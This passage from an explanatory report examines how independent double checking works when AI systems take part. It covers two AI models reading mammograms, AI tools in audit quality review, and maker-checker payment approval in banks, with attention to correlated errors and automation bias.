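|---|---|---|---|
| Lunit's model flagged | 611 | 685 | 95 |
| Norwegian model flagged | 606 | 694 | 93 |
| At least one flagged | 652 | about 715 | 112 |
| Both missed | 89 | about 26 | 96 |
| Both would miss if misses were unrelated | 24 | 4 | 62 |
| Error correlation | 0.60 | about 0.47 | 0.65 |

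The middle column is less certain than the others. Lunit's model missed 56 of these cancers, and radiologists later reviewed 30 that only the Norwegian model had flagged. Both models therefore missed at most 26, assuming the reviewers grouped the cancers by the loose threshold.

Each model found cancers that the other missed. At the strict threshold, Lunit's model alone flagged 46 and the Norwegian model alone flagged 41. But they missed the same cancers far more often than expected by chance. Across all 949 cancers at the loose threshold, the correlation between their misses is about 0.68. This is higher than in either group separately because interval cancers are harder for both models.

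Two radiologists seem to be more independent of each other than the two AI systems are. The earlier data on radiologists' scores in the same national programme imply a correlation between 0.47 and 0.56, again counting cancers found at screening or within two years. In Denmark, the correlation between Lunit's system and a radiologist was 0.50. Lunit's system therefore seems to share more misses with another AI than with a radiologist, although the threshold in the Danish study was much stricter, which may affect the comparison.

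Some of the shared misses were cancers that no reader could have seen. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the images of 46 interval cancers and classified 19 (41%) as truly negative. If 41% of the Norwegian interval cancers were also invisible, and so missed by every reader, excluding them would reduce the correlation to about 0.4 for the two models and to between 0.3 and 0.4 for two radiologists. The gap would narrow, but the models' misses would still be at least as correlated as the radiologists'.

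### Two versions of one product

Using systems from different makers may matter less than one would expect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara on 117,709 mammograms from two other Norwegian centres. The newer version has a different architecture and more varied training data. With a score of 10 counted as a flag, the old version flagged 10.1% of mammograms and the new one 10.7%, close to the rate at the loose threshold in the study of two makers' models.

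| | Both versions flagged | Only the old flagged | Only the new flagged | Neither flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 cancers found at screening | 631 | 11 | 58 | 37 |
| 200 interval cancers | 66 | 24 | 23 | 87 |

The correlation between the two versions' misses is 0.61 across all these cancers, slightly lower than the 0.68 between the two makers' models. The women and hospitals were different, so the small gap may mean nothing. Still, there is no sign here that a second maker's model is a more independent reader than a new version from the first maker.

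It also shows how an update can change which cancers a pair flags while barely changing the AI's total. The old version flagged 90 interval cancers and the new one 89, but 47 of the 200 cancers had moved from one side of the threshold to the other. A programme that checked only the totals would have missed this change. Both radiologists had passed 20 of the 24 cancers that the new version no longer flagged, so pairing either radiologist with the new version would have flagged none of those 20.

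The update would help other women. Of the 58 extra cancers that the new version flagged at screening, 23 had been spotted by only one of the two radiologists. If AI had replaced that radiologist in each case, the old version would have missed the cancer and the new version would have flagged it.

The new version also repeated more of the radiologists' false alarms. Radiologists had recalled 3,071 women who turned out not to have cancer. The old version gave 774 of them a score of 10 and the new version gave 963 that score, an increase of 24%, although the total number of mammograms with that score rose by only 5%. A programme should compare the two versions case by case before it installs an update, and one with two AI readers would have to do this whenever either maker released a new version.

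### More cancers or just more flags?

Two systems together flag more women than one, so the fair comparison is between the pair and a single system with its threshold lowered to flag the same number of women.

At the loose threshold, each of the two models tested in Norway flagged about 45% of interval cancers, and 54% were flagged by at least one of them. Together the models must have flagged between 11.1% and 22.2% of all mammograms, depending on how much their flags overlapped. In Larsen and colleagues' data, the new version of Transpara would flag 20.5% of mammograms instead of 10.7% if the programme counted scores of 9 as well as 10, and its detection of interval cancers would rise from 44.5% to 58%. A single system with a lower threshold might therefore do about as well as the pair.

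In a much larger contest, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) invited teams to build algorithms that could read mammograms without a human. Chen, Partridge and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Algorithms Submitted in the 2023 RSNA Screening Mammography Breast Cancer*, tested 1,537 of the entries on mammograms from 5,415 American and Australian women. They also combined the best entries, recalling a case if any algorithm in the group flagged it.

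| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median algorithm | 27.6% | 98.7% | 1.7% |
| Top-ranked algorithm | 48.6% | 99.5% | 1.5% |
| Top three combined | 60.7% | 98.8% | 2.4% |
| Top ten combined | 67.8% | 97.8% | 3.5% |

In a press release from RSNA (2025), Chen said the team was surprised that the algorithms were "so complementary". The algorithms did find different cancers, but their mistakes were far from independent. The top ten together caught 68% of the cancers. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would have caught about 97%, even assuming that nine of the ten were no better than the median entry.

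The gain may also owe little to diversity. False alarms rose from 0.5% of healthy cases with the top algorithm to 1.2% with the top three and 2.2% with the top ten. Chen and colleagues don't report what the top algorithm would have found with that many false alarms, but the Norwegian study offers a way to estimate it, because it measured both models at two thresholds. If we assume that the scores of cancers and of healthy cases each follow a bell curve, and that the top algorithm's sensitivity would respond to a lower threshold as the Norwegian-tested models' did, it would reach:

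- 58–60% at the false-alarm rate of the top three, which found 60.7%
- 65–68% at the false-alarm rate of the top ten, which found 67.8%

By this estimate, a looser threshold explains most, and possibly all, of the improvement. The estimate is rough because it applies results from one set of algorithms and mammograms to another. Anyone with the contest algorithms' scores could check it directly by comparing the groups and the single algorithm at the same recall rate. Chen gives a partly similar explanation. The teams had set strict thresholds to avoid false alarms, so each algorithm flagged only the cancers it scored highest.

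The contest's top ten algorithms made some of the same mistakes. None flagged a 69-year-old woman's 6 mm cancer, which had spiky edges and was visible from both angles. All ten flagged a 58-year-old woman whose calcium deposits turned out to be harmless. The contestants all received the same training set of about 11,000 screening examinations, so commercial systems might share fewer mistakes. But the two models in the Norwegian study had different training data and still missed many of the same cancers.

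### A weaker partner

Two commercial products for the same job may also differ greatly in quality. Ridley's *Radiologists, AI make a great team in screening mammo* describes an early comparison of three commercial algorithms, which Salim and colleagues published in 2020. They used mammograms from 8,805 Swedish women, 739 of whom had cancer, and set each algorithm's threshold so that its specificity matched the first radiologists' 96.6%. One algorithm then caught 81.9% of the cancers, the other two about 67% each, and the first radiologists 77.4%.

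If a programme had paired the best algorithm with one of the weaker ones, and their misses had a correlation of 0.6, the pair would have caught about 83% of cancers, barely more than the best algorithm alone, and raised more false alarms. The best algorithm and the first radiologist together flagged 88.6% of cancers, although specificity fell to 93%. No other combination of algorithms and radiologists the researchers examined was more sensitive. The algorithms' makers had asked to remain anonymous, so hospitals couldn't use the results to choose a system.

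A recent comparison of AI for chest X-rays found an even wider range. *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals ‘Significant Variability’ with AI CXR Software* (Hall, 2026) reports that products from seven manufacturers detected between 20.8% and 77.8% of lung cancers. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models* adds that the products agreed very little on which patients to flag. Products with such different sensitivities are bound to disagree, so their disagreement is weak evidence that they would work as independent second readers.

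### What the two models both flag

When two AI systems agree, they may both be responding to the same harmless feature. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026) reports 252 mammograms that Lunit's and the Norwegian Computing Center's models both scored in the top 5%, although the two radiologists who first read them had passed them and no cancer appeared within six years. Two radiologists later reviewed 120 of these mammograms. In about 70% of them, each model had marked calcium deposits with no other abnormality. Only 25% of the cancers that both models scored highly appeared as calcium deposits alone.

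Reviewers could dismiss the false alarms much more easily when they had the woman's earlier mammograms, which were available for half of the 120 cases. They gave only 4 of those 60 cases a score that would have sent the woman to arbitration, compared with 25 of the 60 without earlier mammograms, even though they knew that none of the women had cancer. A second AI that sees only the current mammogram may repeat the first one's mistake, whereas a radiologist can check earlier images to see whether the deposits have changed.

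The two models also tend to pick out the same women years before diagnosis. *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026) is a retrospective study of 281 women whose cancer was found at screening and who had attended the two previous rounds. Lunit's model had put 43 of them in its top 10% at both earlier screens, and the Norwegian model had put 47. Both groups included the same 29 women, compared with about 7 expected by chance.

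Each model may have had its own strengths. Of the 14 cancers that only Lunit's model picked out early, 4 appeared as calcium deposits alone by the time of diagnosis, compared with none of the 18 that only the Norwegian model picked out. About half of those 18 had become spiky masses, compared with 3 of the 14. A programme could pair systems based on such differences, but chance could have produced this pattern, because the groups are small and the researchers compared several features.

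### Doing without a human reader

Two AI systems have some advantages over two people. If they run separately, neither can copy the other's answer or put in less effort because another reader will check. They also don't get tired, though the English trial of reading order found no fatigue effect in ordinary batches. A second AI reading would take almost no staff time beyond reviewing the extra flags.

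Both systems read the same images and learn largely from cancers that radiologists found. If a cancer was never detected, its mammogram was probably labelled healthy in the training data, so two unrelated systems could learn to ignore the same signs.

A problem with the images can also affect both systems at once. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* found that one AI system scored a mammogram with cancer higher than a cancer-free one 92.7% of the time on Siemens machines and 89.5% of the time on GE machines. The machines were at different centres, so they may not explain the whole difference. But if a new machine made both AI systems less accurate, their continued agreement would hide the problem, and a radiologist reading blind would be more likely to reveal it.

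Without humans, the programme would also need a fixed rule for disagreements. At the strict threshold in Norway, recalling every woman whom either model flagged would have caught 652 of the 741 cancers found at screening. Recalling only those whom both flagged would have caught 565, fewer than either model alone. A second reader matters for the 87 cancers that only one model flagged, and a third AI trained on similar data might not judge them any better.

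Radiologists could arbitrate instead, but they would be judging mammograms that no other radiologist had flagged. In Stockholm, arbitrators recalled fewer than 1 in 20 women in such cases. The mammograms taken four years before diagnosis suggest that arbitrators would reject many early AI flags. Each model marked the right place in about 60% of the cases it picked out, and reviewers saw nothing or only a non-specific sign in 89% of those correctly marked cases.

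ScreenTrustCAD, MASAI, PRAIM and AITIC did not pair two different AI systems without a human reader, and Britain's EDITH trial won't either. A Norwegian randomised trial is testing AI for triage and had enrolled about 30,000 of a planned 140,000 women when RSNA reported on it. These large trials won't show how safe it would be to rely on two AI readers alone, though a smaller trial elsewhere may have tried it.

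Solveig Hofvind, who heads BreastScreen Norway, has suggested a more cautious use for two models. She told RSNA that when both mark the same location, the case could go straight to arbitration without a radiologist reading it first. Marks seem to be more reliable when both models flag the cancer. Among the interval cancers that both flagged, Lunit's marks were in the right place 82% of the time and the Norwegian model's 79%. When only one model flagged the cancer, Lunit's marks were in the right place 68% of the time (13 of 19) and the Norwegian model's 60% (9 of 15).

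Under this arrangement, radiologists could still read all the other mammograms, so the models could send more cases to arbitration but not clear anyone. The arbitrators would have to recognize the false alarms that the models share, including many harmless calcium deposits, and would need earlier mammograms to do this well.

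## What does AI change in the review of a financial audit?

In medical double reading, both radiologists look at the same mammogram, but the second reviewer of an audit mostly reads what the audit team wrote and sees the company's records only if the team put them in its file. Audit firms use AI mainly before this review, to help the team decide which records to examine. If the AI does not flag a false record, the reviewer may find nothing in the file to question.

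### Five layers of checking

Suppose a retailer has booked £3 million of January's sales in December, overstating its sales for the year. A junior auditor tests some December invoices and writes up the results in a work paper. A manager reads it and may ask for more tests. The engagement partner, who leads the audit, reviews the documents on the most important matters and signs the report. Before the firm issues the report, an engagement quality reviewer from outside the team evaluates the team's main judgments. The regulator may later inspect the audit, but by then investors have usually relied on the report.

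Only some audits need an engagement quality review. XRB, New Zealand's accounting standard-setter, lists three groups: audits of listed companies, audits for which the law requires a review, and audits that the firm itself considers risky enough to need one.

The international rules for these reviews are in the *International Standard on Quality Management 2*, or ISQM 2. The American rules are in AS 1220, from the PCAOB. They are similar:

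| | ISQM 2 | AS 1220 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may review | A partner, another person in the firm or an outsider, with enough competence, time and authority | A partner or equivalent in the firm, or an outsider, with the competence to lead the audit |
| Former engagement partners | Must wait at least two years | Must sit out two audits, though some small firms are exempt |
| What the reviewer examines | Selected documents on the team's significant judgments, the accounts and the draft report | Judgments about planning, significant risks, misstatements and weak controls, the accounts and the draft report |
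| Power over the report | The partner may not date it until the review is complete | The client may not use it until the reviewer approves |

Both standards describe the reviewer as an individual, so a firm can't appoint software to the role, but a reviewer may use software.

The waiting period exists because an audit team often faces the same judgments every year. An engagement partner who became the reviewer straight away would be checking their own earlier decisions. ISQM 2 also treats an engagement partner who is domineering or decides the reviewer's pay as a threat to the review.

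AS 1220 sets a fairly low standard for approval. Reviewers may give it only if, after a careful review, they know of no significant deficiency, such as the team's failure to gather enough evidence, but they don't have to establish that there is none.

Neither ISQM 2 nor AS 1220 provides for anything like blind reading, and ISQM 2 does not require the reviewer to collect evidence. A good reviewer may still notice that something is missing, and AS 1220 covers significant risks that the reviewer identifies and the team missed. But the reviewer has to think of such a risk with little help from the file.

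The layers therefore catch fewer errors than they would if each reviewer checked independently. Suppose each of the four layers inside the firm, working alone, would miss half of the errors of a certain kind. If their misses were unrelated, 6% of those errors would get past all four. If each reviewer instead accepted the previous person's conclusion half of the time and otherwise checked independently, 21% would get past.

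### What inspectors find afterwards

PCAOB inspectors concluded that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. In nearly all these cases, the engagement quality reviewer must have missed or accepted the problem.

These percentages make auditing look worse than it is, because inspectors choose many audits for their risk, and an audit with too little evidence may still have reached the right conclusion. They also don't measure the share of deficient audits that reviewers miss. If 39 of 100 audits are deficient after review, the reviewers may have corrected none, or they may have corrected another 39 and so caught half. Firms would have to record what their reviewers changed to know which is true.

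Other evidence on the quality of these reviews is mostly descriptive. *Engagement Quality Review*, by PCAOB staff, found that reviewers became involved earlier in audits after AS 1220 took effect. It also found some signs of better audits, but could not show that the standard had caused the improvement. South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA (2019), reported that its inspections often found reviewers who were not objective enough, sometimes even when they had played no part in the audit.

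### Scoring a million journal entries

A journal entry records an amount in a company's accounts, with a date, a description and the person who posted it. Someone who wants to falsify the accounts often has to post a false entry, so auditors search the entries for signs of fraud. They have traditionally used fixed rules, which pick out entries with certain values or posting times, for example. AI can instead compare each entry with all the others. An invented case in the FRC's *AI in audit* (2025), guidance from Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, goes roughly as follows:

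1. The team checks that the ledger is complete and accurate, and that each entry has the necessary details.
2. An AI model scores every entry by how unusual it is for this company.
3. Rule-based tests run alongside the model and look for known warning signs, such as odd combinations of accounts.
4. The tool weighs the results together and marks entries above a threshold as high risk.
5. Staff find out why the tool picked each of these entries, then gather evidence on whether it is fraudulent.

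The rules are still necessary because the model finds unusual entries, which are not always the wrong ones. If a manager posts a false entry to the same odd account every month, the pattern is normal for that company and the model may not flag it. A model trained on the company's earlier records could have the same weakness if the fraud began years ago. Unlike cancer, fraud also involves a person who can adapt, for example by keeping false entries close to the usual size.

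Suppose a company has 1,000,000 entries, of which 100 are misstated. An AI tool flags 80% of the misstated entries and 0.2% of the sound ones, about 2,080 in all. Staff investigate every flagged entry. They clear all the sound ones but recognise only 75% of the misstated ones.

| Outcome | Misstated entries | What the quality reviewer could find in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and recognised | 60 | The entry and the team's correct conclusion |
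| Flagged but wrongly cleared | 20 | The entry and the team's mistaken explanation |
| Never flagged | 20 | Nothing |

In this example, the tool flags 2,080 entries, of which 80 are misstated. A random sample of that size would contain 0.2 misstated entries on average. Even so, 25 of every 26 flagged entries are sound, so staff get used to finding innocent explanations. A lower threshold might raise the number of misstated entries flagged from 80 to 90. If it also raised the share of sound entries flagged from 0.2% to 1%, staff would have about 8,000 more entries to investigate. At ten minutes each, that is over 1,300 hours of work to find at most 10 more misstatements.

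A quality reviewer who reads the file carefully might question some of the 20 mistaken explanations, but reading the file will not reveal the 20 entries that the tool never flagged. To catch those, the reviewer would have to doubt the tool or notice that the company's results make little sense.

These error rates are invented, because the FRC's publications give none for a tool in use. The example also gives every misstatement equal weight, but an auditor's job is to find those large enough to matter to investors. Missing one £3 million error may make the whole audit a failure, even though missing 19 trivial ones may do no harm.

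Staff can sometimes work out from a false alarm what the tool has missed. In the FRC example, the AI flags some entries because their values are unusual for their description and time of posting. Staff find that the values are correct, so the other entries with the same description, which the AI did not flag, might be the suspicious ones. The team investigates those too and finds that the transactions are genuine but the descriptions are wrong, which it would have missed if it had checked only the flagged entries.

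Staff must be able to see why the tool flagged an entry, so the hypothetical firm requires the tool to show which features contributed most to the entry's score. If the tool uses a neural network, these explanations are approximate. They relate the entry's features to its score without showing how the network processed them.

### Contracts, board minutes and draft work papers

Audit firms also use language models, which can read text that older tools could not. The FRC's factsheet on its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* lists current and potential uses, such as matching invoices and other documents to the items being tested, translating documents, summarising minutes and sorting contracts by risk. Some tools can carry out several steps of an audit procedure with little human instruction.

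In March 2026 the regulator, the FRC, published *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance*, which contains two invented examples that give the human very different roles.

One firm uses a language model to summarise a company's board minutes and point out what might matter to the audit. The auditor must still read the minutes. This saves less time than relying on the summary alone, but it gives the auditor a chance to notice what the model left out. But if the auditor reads the summary first, the check is "primed", as most double checks in hospitals are.

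The other firm uses a model to choose which sales contracts its auditors will test. The model extracts terms that may signal a problem with the company's revenue, such as refunds or contingent payments, then evaluates less clear-cut points, such as whether the customer gains control of the goods gradually. A separate component turns the results into a risk score, and auditors test the contracts that score above a threshold. The model can refer doubtful points to a human. Otherwise, nobody checks its classification of each contract, and auditors only consider whether the overall result fits what they know about the company.

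This is triage, as in the Spanish screening study, where the AI cleared most mammograms. A contract that the model wrongly scores as low risk may never get a human reader. Auditors already test only a sample of contracts, so the AI changes which ones go unread. With a random sample, every bad contract has the same chance of selection, and auditors can calculate how many they are likely to miss. But a model that misinterprets a particular clause will pass over every contract that contains it.

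Language models can also draft work papers, and others can review a file for omissions and inconsistencies. Those that review files come closest to an AI second reviewer. Such a model could find a test without a conclusion, or two work papers that contradict each other, and it could read the entire file when a human reviewer reads only part. But it would share the human reviewer's main limitation, because it can't compare the file with a contract that nobody put in it.

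The FRC suggests having one model review another's work, because different models may have different biases. It adds that a model can also usefully review its own output if it gets different instructions. The guidance gives no error rates for either arrangement, so a firm would have to measure how many mistakes the two reviews share before counting them as separate checks.

The guidance also suggests that human reviewers may form their own view and compare it with the AI's, for instance by listing the main risks in an audit themselves. This would be closest to blind reading if they wrote their list before seeing the AI's and kept it in the file, but the guidance specifies neither. The guidance mentions automation bias in at least five places, but gives it no more than a sentence or so each time. Auditors learn that they should be aware of the bias, but very little about how to avoid it. In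 *How helpful is FRC guidance on generative and agentic AI*, from ICAEW, the British institute of chartered accountants, a commentator named Clark complains that the bias gets only one paragraph, which is slightly unfair given how often the term appears.

### What firms know about their tools

The *Thematic Review* (2025) by the FRC, the audit regulator, examined how the six largest British audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) test and monitor their technology. All six tested their tools before using them widely, but none formally measured whether a tool made audits better or worse. They mostly counted how many teams used each tool, typically to manage software licences.

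Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations when they certified it, although others put them in training material. Some older tools had never been certified. Firms usually retested a tool only after a change, and generally relied on the person responsible for the tool to notice when a change required a retest. One firm required a retest at least every three years.

The firms supplied this information in 2024, when they used generative AI only for chatbots and similar aids, so their practice may have improved since. But the lack of monitoring was a serious weakness. Researchers in London noticed within weeks that Google's system was flagging too many women, but an audit firm that knows only how many teams use a tool could not detect a similar problem.

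The 2026 guidance goes further by suggesting that firms monitor a tool's output quality and patterns of failure, and consider recertifying it if an update materially changes its performance. This matters because an outside supplier may update a language model without the audit firm's involvement. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes the guidance as the first of its kind from any audit regulator. Firms don't have to follow it, however, and eight audit firms belong to the working group that helped develop it.

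American rules regulate how auditors use a tool's results more than how accurate the tool must be. In 2024 the PCAOB adopted amendments on "technology-assisted analysis", which apply to audits of financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025. Auditors who use software to pick out items for investigation must consider whether those items reveal misstatements, weak controls or risks that they had overlooked. The amendments set no minimum detection rate, so a firm can investigate every flagged item properly and still not know how many misstatements the software misses.

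### Will auditors believe the tool?

Auditors may also disregard a tool that is right. In *Man Versus Machine* (2022), an early experiment, Commerford and colleagues asked auditors to evaluate a complex estimate in a client's accounts and gave them evidence that contradicted the client's figure. Some believed the evidence came from their firm's AI system, and others believed it came from a human specialist. Those who thought it came from AI proposed smaller corrections to the accounts, especially when the client had based its estimate on relatively objective inputs.

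Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, and the Stockholm arbitrators may have shown it too. Auditors have a further reason to hesitate, because asking for a correction means arguing with a client, and citing the software's disagreement may seem a weak way to begin. In the journal example, algorithm aversion would increase the number of flagged misstatements that staff wrongly clear.

The experiment doesn't show how auditors react when a tool finds nothing wrong. They may relax, as radiologists seem to, and the temptation may be even greater because a clean result saves them work and keeps the client happy. An auditor could therefore distrust the AI's warnings and still rely too much on it when it flags nothing.

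### When the team and the reviewer rely on one tool

AI creates a new way for every layer of an audit to miss the same error. Suppose a language model summarises a company's contracts and leaves out a clause that lets a customer return £3 million of goods. The junior auditor writes a work paper from the summary, and the manager and the partner find it clear and consistent. The quality reviewer uses the firm's AI assistant to check whether the file supports the team's conclusion. The check finds no problem because the clause isn't in the file, and all four people approve the conclusion without reading the contract.

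This can happen even if nobody is careless or deferential. A screening programme can stop one reader from copying another by hiding the first result. Hiding the team's conclusion from the audit reviewer would not help, because the team and the reviewer would still be working from the same incomplete summary.

The damage depends on how good the tool is. Suppose 100 contracts contain a problem, and an auditor who reads the originals misses 30% of them. Assume an error correlation of 0.3 between any two separate readings, whether a person or the tool does them:

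| Who relies on what | Both miss if the tool misses 10% | Both miss if the tool misses 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Team and reviewer both read the originals | 15 | 15 |
| Team and reviewer both rely on the tool | 10 | 30 |
| Team relies on the tool, reviewer reads the originals | 7 | 15 |

If the tool is good, sharing it is better than having two people read everything. The FRC accepts this kind of reasoning and says a firm may tolerate more errors from a tool if the audit as a whole becomes more reliable. But if the tool misses 30% of problems, perhaps because a client uses unfamiliar wording, the shared arrangement misses twice as many as two people would. A firm that had a reviewer read the originals would be no worse off than before it adopted the tool.

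The current standards don't require anyone to use this safer arrangement. The reviewer has to read selected documents from the team's file, but the file may contain only the AI's summary of the contracts. A reviewer worried about this can ask the team for further evidence under ISQM 2. It would be sensible to use that power routinely and have someone read a few of the original contracts before seeing the summary. This would take far less time than reading them all.

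A faulty tool can also do wider damage than a careless auditor, because hundreds of teams may use it. That makes the firm's quality controls more important. The new American standard for these controls, the PCAOB's QC 1000, is due to take effect on 15 December 2026, a year later than originally planned. The PCAOB's interim standards apply until then, and some paragraphs of AS 1220 change on the same day. Bramwell (2026) reports in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* that the PCAOB amended QC 1000 in September and the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved the amendments on 2 November.

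Under one of the amendments described by the PCAOB (2026), a firm that finds a deficiency in one audit now has to look for similar ones in other audits only if the deficiency led, or could lead, to insufficient evidence or a wrong overall conclusion. Deficiencies caused by an AI tool that overlooks misstatements would often meet that condition. Finding the first such deficiency and recognising that the tool caused it is harder, since the audit file may look normal.

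### Testing the tool and the reviewer together

A firm can't easily find the misstatements a tool misses by checking a sample of the entries it did not flag. In the journal example, 20 of the 997,920 unflagged entries are misstated, or about 1 in 50,000. Staff would have to examine around 140,000 randomly chosen unflagged entries to have a 95% chance of finding even one misstatement.

A much cheaper way to estimate the tool's sensitivity would be to plant known errors in a copy of the ledger. If the tool flagged 80 of 100, the estimate would be 80%, give or take about 8 percentage points. The planted errors would need to resemble real ones, which is difficult because firms know least about the frauds that nobody has caught. Still, a rough estimate would be much more useful than a count of how many teams use the tool.

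There seems to be no audit trial comparable to ScreenTrustCAD or MASAI. Such a trial would be difficult with real audits because researchers could not count the misstatements that everybody missed. The simulation in which nurses checked medicines with planted errors is a better model. Researchers could give audit teams and quality reviewers copies of the same company's records, with planted errors, and randomly decide whether the team, the reviewer, both or neither may use an AI tool. If reviewers caught fewer of the team's misses when both used it, firms would know how much protection they lose by giving everyone the same software.

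## Can software be one of the two pairs of eyes in a bank?

Suppose a company asks its bank to pay a supplier £250,000. One employee, called the maker, enters the supplier's name, account number and the amount. A second employee, the checker, compares the entry with the company's instruction and either approves it or sends it back. For a very large payment, a third employee may have to release the money. The payment system blocks anyone from using the same login for two of these steps.

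The checker normally sees what the maker typed, so this is a primed check, like most checks by nurses. Some systems instead have the checker re-enter the amount and account number without seeing the first entry, and hold the payment if the entries don't match. This catches typing errors, but not a misunderstanding both employees share.

### Three approvals, one misunderstanding

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to pass on about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of the cosmetics maker Revlon, but it sent them nearly $900 million, most of it the bank's own money.

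According to the trial court's 2021 findings, Citibank's loan software required staff to enter the transaction as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan. To keep the principal inside the bank, they then had to set three fields to redirect it to an internal account. The maker set only one, believing that was enough. The checker and a third person, the approver, believed the same and passed the entry. The maker and the checker worked for a contractor in India and the approver was a Citibank manager in Delaware, but their judgments were still not independent.

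If three people each overlook 5% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, 1 error in 8,000 gets past all of them. Here all three relied on the same belief about the software, so the second and third approvals added no protection. Blind retyping would not have helped, since all three would have filled in the same field. The software warned that money would leave the bank, but not how much. The staff expected the interest to leave, so the warning gave them no reason to doubt the entry.

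Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, which the trial judge allowed. An appeals court ruled for Citibank in September 2022, according to Mayer Brown's *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win In $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022). By that December, Citibank had settled with all ten remaining lenders.

A second Citigroup error was larger, but no money left the bank. In April 2024 Citigroup credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, as Gandel and Franklin reported in *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'* (2025). Staff were working on a rarely used backup screen that filled the amount field with 15 zeros. The maker should have deleted the zeros, but both the maker and the checker missed them. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the payment was posted, and the bank reversed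 the credit several hours later.

The third employee succeeded by looking at different evidence. In the Revlon case, the three people needed to see the total about to leave the bank, and a fourth person approving the same screen would probably have failed too.

### What ordinary software already checks

Ordinary software is good at this kind of comparison. A limit holds any payment above a set amount, and a limit of $1 trillion would have stopped the $81 trillion credit. Matching compares a payment with an invoice or an expected sum. It would have stopped the Revlon transfer if the software had compared the outgoing total with the interest due. Sanctions screening compares names with official lists, and fraud screening scores payments by how suspicious they look. TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reports that financial firms already use AI in checks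 against money laundering.

When a bank adds these checks to the review by two employees, the software works like an AI third reader in screening. As long as the employees stay careful, the bank loses only the time spent on false alarms.

False alarms can still lead to errors. At Citigroup, a sanctions check had blocked the $280 payment. Staff cleared it, but it stayed stuck, so they used the backup screen. A bank should therefore apply its limits and matching to manual workarounds too, because staff use these workarounds for unusual payments and have little practice with them.

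### Two votes on a loan

German rules require two departments to approve a loan that carries significant risk. Under *MaRisk* (2026), the minimum requirements for risk management set by the regulator BaFin, one vote comes from the business side (*Markt*), which brings in customers, and the other from the risk side (*Marktfolge*). If they disagree, the bank must refuse the loan or pass the decision to a higher level. When a committee decides, the other members must not be able to outvote the risk side.

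This is the either-flags rule, with escalation in place of arbitration. It protects against a bias that radiologists don't have, since the business side gains from making loans. A risk officer who is no better than the business side at judging borrowers can still be useful, because nobody rewards the officer for approving loans.

The two votes are much less independent in what they examine. The risk side must have access to all the important loan documents, but it doesn't have to repeat the business side's work. It only has to check that the decision is understandable and defensible, which BaFin calls a plausibility check. This role is similar to that of an audit's quality reviewer.

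Banks may use automated decisions in lending if they specify the products, customer segments and limits for which these are allowed. This is easiest in low-risk lending, such as standardised consumer loans, where a bank may require only one vote. For the risk-side vote on larger loans, BaFin's text refers to the responsible "employee", which seems to mean a person.

AI can influence both votes even when people cast them. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that DBS, a Singaporean bank, is building controls for AI agents that help prepare credit memos, which set out the case for a loan. If an agent drafts the memo and leaves out a debt, both departments may miss it, as with the AI contract summary in an audit. A plausibility check is weak protection because language models write plausible text even when they are wrong. The risk department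 could guard against this by assessing the borrower's ability to repay from the original documents before reading the memo.

The current version of *MaRisk* dates from 30 June 2026. It no longer covers the large banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BaFin's 9th revision of the MaRisk* (2026). A covering letter by Speer (2026) gives banks until 1 January 2027 to meet any additional requirements.

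### An agent as the maker

The clearest published example of AI in payment approval comes from BNY, a New York bank that moves $2.5 trillion a day. Microsoft's *The making of a Frontier Firm* describes nearly 140 "digital employees" there, each made of several AI agents, with its own login and human supervisor. Microsoft supplies some of BNY's AI tools, so it has an interest in making them look good.

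The first of these agents built for payments corrects addresses on international transfers. It reads the address, uses a mapping service to work out whether "York" is in Britain, South Africa or Western Australia, and corrects the country code. It then submits the payment for a human to review, so the agent is the maker and a person is still the checker. Work that took five or six minutes now takes less than 30 seconds.

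Microsoft gives no error rates, so the effect on mistakes is unknown, but the copying formula shows what it depends on. Suppose BNY's staff had to correct 3,000 payments a day and got 2% of them wrong, and human checkers missed a fifth of those 60 errors. Twelve wrong payments a day would go through. Now suppose the agent gets only 0.5% wrong, but the checkers come to trust it so much that they accept half of its corrections without looking:

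| Who makes the correction | Wrong corrections | Checker misses | Wrong payments sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 60 | 20% | 12 |
| Agent, checker looks at everything | 15 | 20% | 3 |
| Agent, checker accepts half unread | 15 | 60% | 9 |
| Same, after the agent's error rate rises to 2% | 60 | 60% | 36 |

As in screening, the agent's accuracy makes up for the lost independence only while the agent stays accurate. A new address format could make it less accurate and lead to three times as many wrong payments as under the old arrangement before anyone noticed.

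In Microsoft's account, reviewers were sending back some of the agent's work. The team concluded that the work was not wrong and that the reviewers were following old habits, and responded with "coaching, recalibration, retraining". That may have been right, but returned payments are also the main sign that a checker is still checking. Before a bank discourages returns, someone who doesn't know who prepared each payment should judge whether the reviewers were right to return it.

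### An agent as the checker

AI can also check work that a person or another agent has prepared. BNY told HR Grapevine (2025) that its digital employees already validated payment instructions. Such an agent could compare a payment with the contract behind it, which fixed rules can't easily do. Letting it approve the payment as well is a separate decision, and supervisors have become more cautious about allowing that.

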